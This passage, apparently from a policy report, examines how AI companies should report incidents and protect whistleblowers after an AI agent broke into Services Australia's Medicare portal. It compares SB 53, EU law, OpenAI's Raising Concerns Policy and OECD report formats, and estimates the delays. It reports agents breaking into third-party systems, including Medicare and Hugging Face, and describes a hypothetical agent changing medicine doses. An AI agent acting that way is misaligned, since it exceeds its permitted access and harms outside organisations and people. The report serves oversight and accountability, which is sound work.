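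SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, so an engineer who wanted to report the Medicare intrusion couldn't be confident that the law protected her. California's broader general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of state or federal law to a government agency, and an agent's break-in might involve such a violation.

In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Staff may report to an authority without first reporting to their employer. Whoever receives the report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. If a whistleblower's report reaches the wrong authority, that authority must forward it to the right one and tell the sender. This forwarding rule does not cover companies reporting their own incidents.

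OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, contractors and interns. They can take a safety concern to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which lets investigators ask the person who raised the concern questions without learning their identity. The compliance team and relevant experts may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee.

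OpenAI treats complaints about misconduct more formally than concerns about AI safety. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such targets for safety concerns, and OpenAI does not consider its review of them a formal investigation. The board committee hears of a concern only if somebody chooses to escalate it, so SB 53's quarterly reports to directors are a useful addition.

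How freely staff may speak depends on the listener.

| Listener | Position under OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|
| Managers, compliance or the Integrity Line | OpenAI encourages it and prohibits retaliation |
| A regulator, police force, legislature or other authority | Staff may report in good faith without telling OpenAI first |
| A company or website owner that an agent has affected | No express permission, and unauthorised disclosure of confidential information is misconduct |
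| A journalist or outside researcher | As above, though EU law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances |

In the EU, those circumstances include an imminent danger to the public and a failure by the company or an authority to act on an earlier report in time.

The third row shows a serious gap. In August 2026, an OpenAI engineer who thought the company was taking too long over the Medicare intrusion could have called the Australian police. An engineer who thought the same about the German wiki had no comparable right to email its moderator, the person who needed to know. OpenAI's dismissal of a researcher who, in its view, had used "unsanctioned channels" probably discouraged others from trying.

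Permission to speak to an authority doesn't extend to all information. US federal law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect publishing the secret. Users' conversations and model weights need even more care, and an employee can normally explain an incident without handing over either. The dates, the name of the affected organisation and a description of what the agent did would usually be enough for an official to start questioning the company.

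Other companies have published less about their arrangements. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy, with a route to the board if the complaint concerned the officer in charge. It also said it wouldn't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an unnamed lab with a similar anonymous channel. A channel for policy breaches doesn't cover every problem, because a company can delay telling a victim for a month without breaching any policy it has written.

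### What about false alarms?

The main objection to side channels is that they can spread unchecked claims. An engineer at Larch might see an agent changing medicine doses and report an attack on a hospital, when the hospital was a simulation that another team had built. If an authority then warns real hospitals, doctors lose time and Larch loses some credibility for a mistake it could have corrected in five minutes. False reports can also arrive in large numbers, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that a reporting system needs some way to filter them out.

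This is a good reason to control what happens after a report arrives, but a weaker reason to stop people from sending one. Whistleblower rules generally protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they can't prove it, and someone who must prove a claim first may need evidence that only managers can see. An authority can mark the report as unverified, keep it private and ask the company for its account within a day. OpenAI's policy withholds protection from anyone who knowingly makes a false report. Anonymity makes follow-up harder, as Wei and Heim note, but a two-way system such as the Integrity Line partly solves this.

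An investigation also needs colleagues willing to confirm or correct the claim. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a theoretical paper on Britain's National Health Service, argues that colleagues hold back when investigators treat a report as an accusation against the whole team. It recommends first establishing whether the failure was individual or systemic, then telling staff the answer, and only then asking for their evidence, on terms that separate it from their own conduct. At an AI company, this would mean assuring an engineer that explaining a colleague's logs won't lead to an inquiry into her own tests.

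### Hybrid designs

A company can combine a coordinator with direct contact between specialists. Suppose Larch finds out at 10am on a Tuesday that its agent has entered a hospital's server.

1. By noon, Larch's engineer sends the hospital's security team the times, the server's address and the flaw, with a copy to Larch's coordinator.
2. The coordinator simultaneously sends a short, plain account to the hospital's chief executive and the national cyber agency. This makes it a *paired notice*, in which the technical and senior recipients hear at the same time and both messages carry the same reference number.
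3. Both messages list what Larch doesn't yet know, and say that the next update will come at 5pm, even if there is nothing to add.
4. Each asks for a reply from a person within four hours. If none comes, the coordinator telephones.
5. An office that receives a message meant for another forwards it and tells Larch where it went.

The coordinator keeps the facts consistent and sees who has received what, while the two groups of engineers talk to each other directly. If the coordinator is ill, the hospital's security team still gets the message it needs most. The design has drawbacks compared with a single mailbox. Two recipients may ask different people at Larch the same question, and a chief executive who receives a notice about every trivial event will soon stop reading them. Larch would probably want to send the senior notice only when its agent has got past somebody's security, changed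 something or reached private data.

Wei and Heim suggest that a law could require a first report shortly after a severe incident and let the company amend it later. Scheduled updates make early reports easier for lawyers to accept, because a company that has promised a correction doesn't have to defend everything in its first report. OpenAI already intends to publish "an initial notice as soon as possible" in cases that affect third parties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, but that sets no deadline for telling the affected party.

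A no-wrong-door rule works only if the person who opens a message can recognise it as an incident report, and Optus's email looked like a report of a minor fault. The rule should therefore require staff to forward reports before assessing them. The right office will then receive more unimportant reports, but that is better than missing a real incident.

Larch can test all of this with fairly little effort if some of its routine test messages describe a fictional incident and arrive at an inconvenient hour.

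### What should a report contain?

The most developed format comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible criteria from four existing systems, including a database of product recalls, and kept 29. Seven are compulsory:

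- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

The reporting format makes the date, the country, the name of the system and the name of its developer optional. This makes sense if anyone may submit a report, since a member of the public may not know these details. But an AI company could fill in every compulsory field without giving the date or naming the country. The format's main purpose is to let governments compare incidents, not respond to them. It has no field for when the developer discovered the incident, who else has received a report, or when the next update is due. Governments can add compulsory questions, and those three would be the most useful for coordination.

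Wei and Heim propose no form. They set out seven choices that a government should make before it designs one:

- whether the purpose is learning or accountability
- who reports, and to whom
- which types of incident count
- whether to include events that caused no harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

The number of reports depends heavily on whether an incident must have caused harm to count. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. The OECD's format accepts events that could plausibly have led to harm, but most of the new laws do not.

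*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses on outsiders who find flaws in AI systems. It proposes a standard flaw report that would help developers reproduce and triage the problem, legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a central body that would send reports to every company that might have the same flaw. Such a body would have been useful for the fault at Irregular, a testing firm whose machines had live internet access during tests for several developers, because more than one company needed to know. It would help less when an agent has already entered an organisation's systems, because that organisation needs to be told directly.

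Researchers disagree about how much free text a report should include. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incidents involving AI agents, recommends avoiding it to protect privacy. Reporters would choose from categories broad enough that a rare combination couldn't identify anyone. The paper also points to the EU's aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details, and protect fair treatment for people who report. This approach is sensible for a database that many companies share, but a person responding to an incident needs a full account. If OpenAI had ticked "software vulnerability" in September, the category would have been correct, but Services Australia would have learned even less than it did from the email. Larch could send the full account to the people who have to act and the categories to everyone who wants to learn from the incident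 later.

Other proposals leave more room for unexpected incidents. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose adapting adverse event reporting from fields such as healthcare, because many of AI's risks appear only after a system is in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar case and adds that the amount of supporting documentation could depend on the incident's severity. This would speed up reporting, provided that the first report of a severe incident doesn't have to include all the documents.

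### Would these rules have helped in Australia?

The answers below are inferences from the published dates, not evidence. Nobody can rerun the Medicare case with different rules, and the people involved might have ignored those rules. As before, the table divides the 92 days into the 54 before OpenAI documented the intrusion, the next 29 before it wrote to Services Australia, and the last nine before the prime minister's office heard.

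| Rule | The 54 days | The 29 days | The 9 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinator at OpenAI | No effect | Could shorten or lengthen them | Only by choosing more recipients |
| Notice within 72 hours, with partial facts | No effect | Saves about 26 days | No effect |
| Protected side channel | No effect while nobody knew | Might help, if somebody used it | Little effect |
| Paired notices | No effect | No effect | Saves up to 9 days |
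| No-wrong-door rule | No effect | No effect | Saves about 4 days for ASD, the cyber agency |
| Reply from a person within four hours | No effect | No effect | Saves a day, or perhaps four |
| Scheduled updates | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Contact list tested by exercises | No effect | No effect | Saves up to a day and a half |

The savings overlap, so they can't be added together. Early notice saves by far the most, and it needs no new office or portal. If the notice period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to send written notice by 15 August. A coordinator without such a deadline might have pressed the investigators to hurry, or might have wanted the same facts they did. OpenAI's policy already gave staff a side channel by allowing them to contact an authority, but there is no public sign that anyone used it.

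A required reply would probably have shortened the nine days by more than the hours the email went unread. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on Thursday. If OpenAI had telephoned after four hours of silence, the agency's staff could have started work on Thursday morning instead of finding the email on Friday afternoon. The checks that confirmed the flaw took two working days, Monday and Tuesday. If they had started on Thursday, they would have ended on Friday, and the portal might have gone offline four days earlier.

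Paired notices could have reached the prime minister's office on the first day, but they would have contained a claim that nobody in Australia had checked. Katy Gallagher said the inbox attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware. An official who already knew somebody at OpenAI could have confirmed within minutes that the company had sent the message, though not that everything in it was true. The no-wrong-door rule would have helped only if it required staff to forward the email before validating it. ASD would then have received it on Friday 11 September instead of the following Tuesday, and the AI Safety Institute would have learned of it roughly eight days sooner.

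Scheduled updates would have made more difference to what officials knew than to when they first heard. Gallagher's staff wouldn't have had to work out from news reports when OpenAI might publish, and officials might not have waited until 22 September for a proper technical briefing.

With early notice and paired messages, the prime minister's office might have heard about the Medicare intrusion after about 57 days instead of 92. None of the external reporting rules affects the first 54 days, before OpenAI found the intrusion, but better communication inside the company might have shortened them. OpenAI's security staff looked into an alert about other agents on 27 June, eight days after the intrusion, but the company began its wider search only in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose that search began on 20 July, when OpenAI learned of the attack, and took 23 days to find the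 Medicare case on 12 August. If the alert had reached someone with the authority to start the same search on 27 June, OpenAI might have found the intrusion on 20 July, after 31 days instead of 54.
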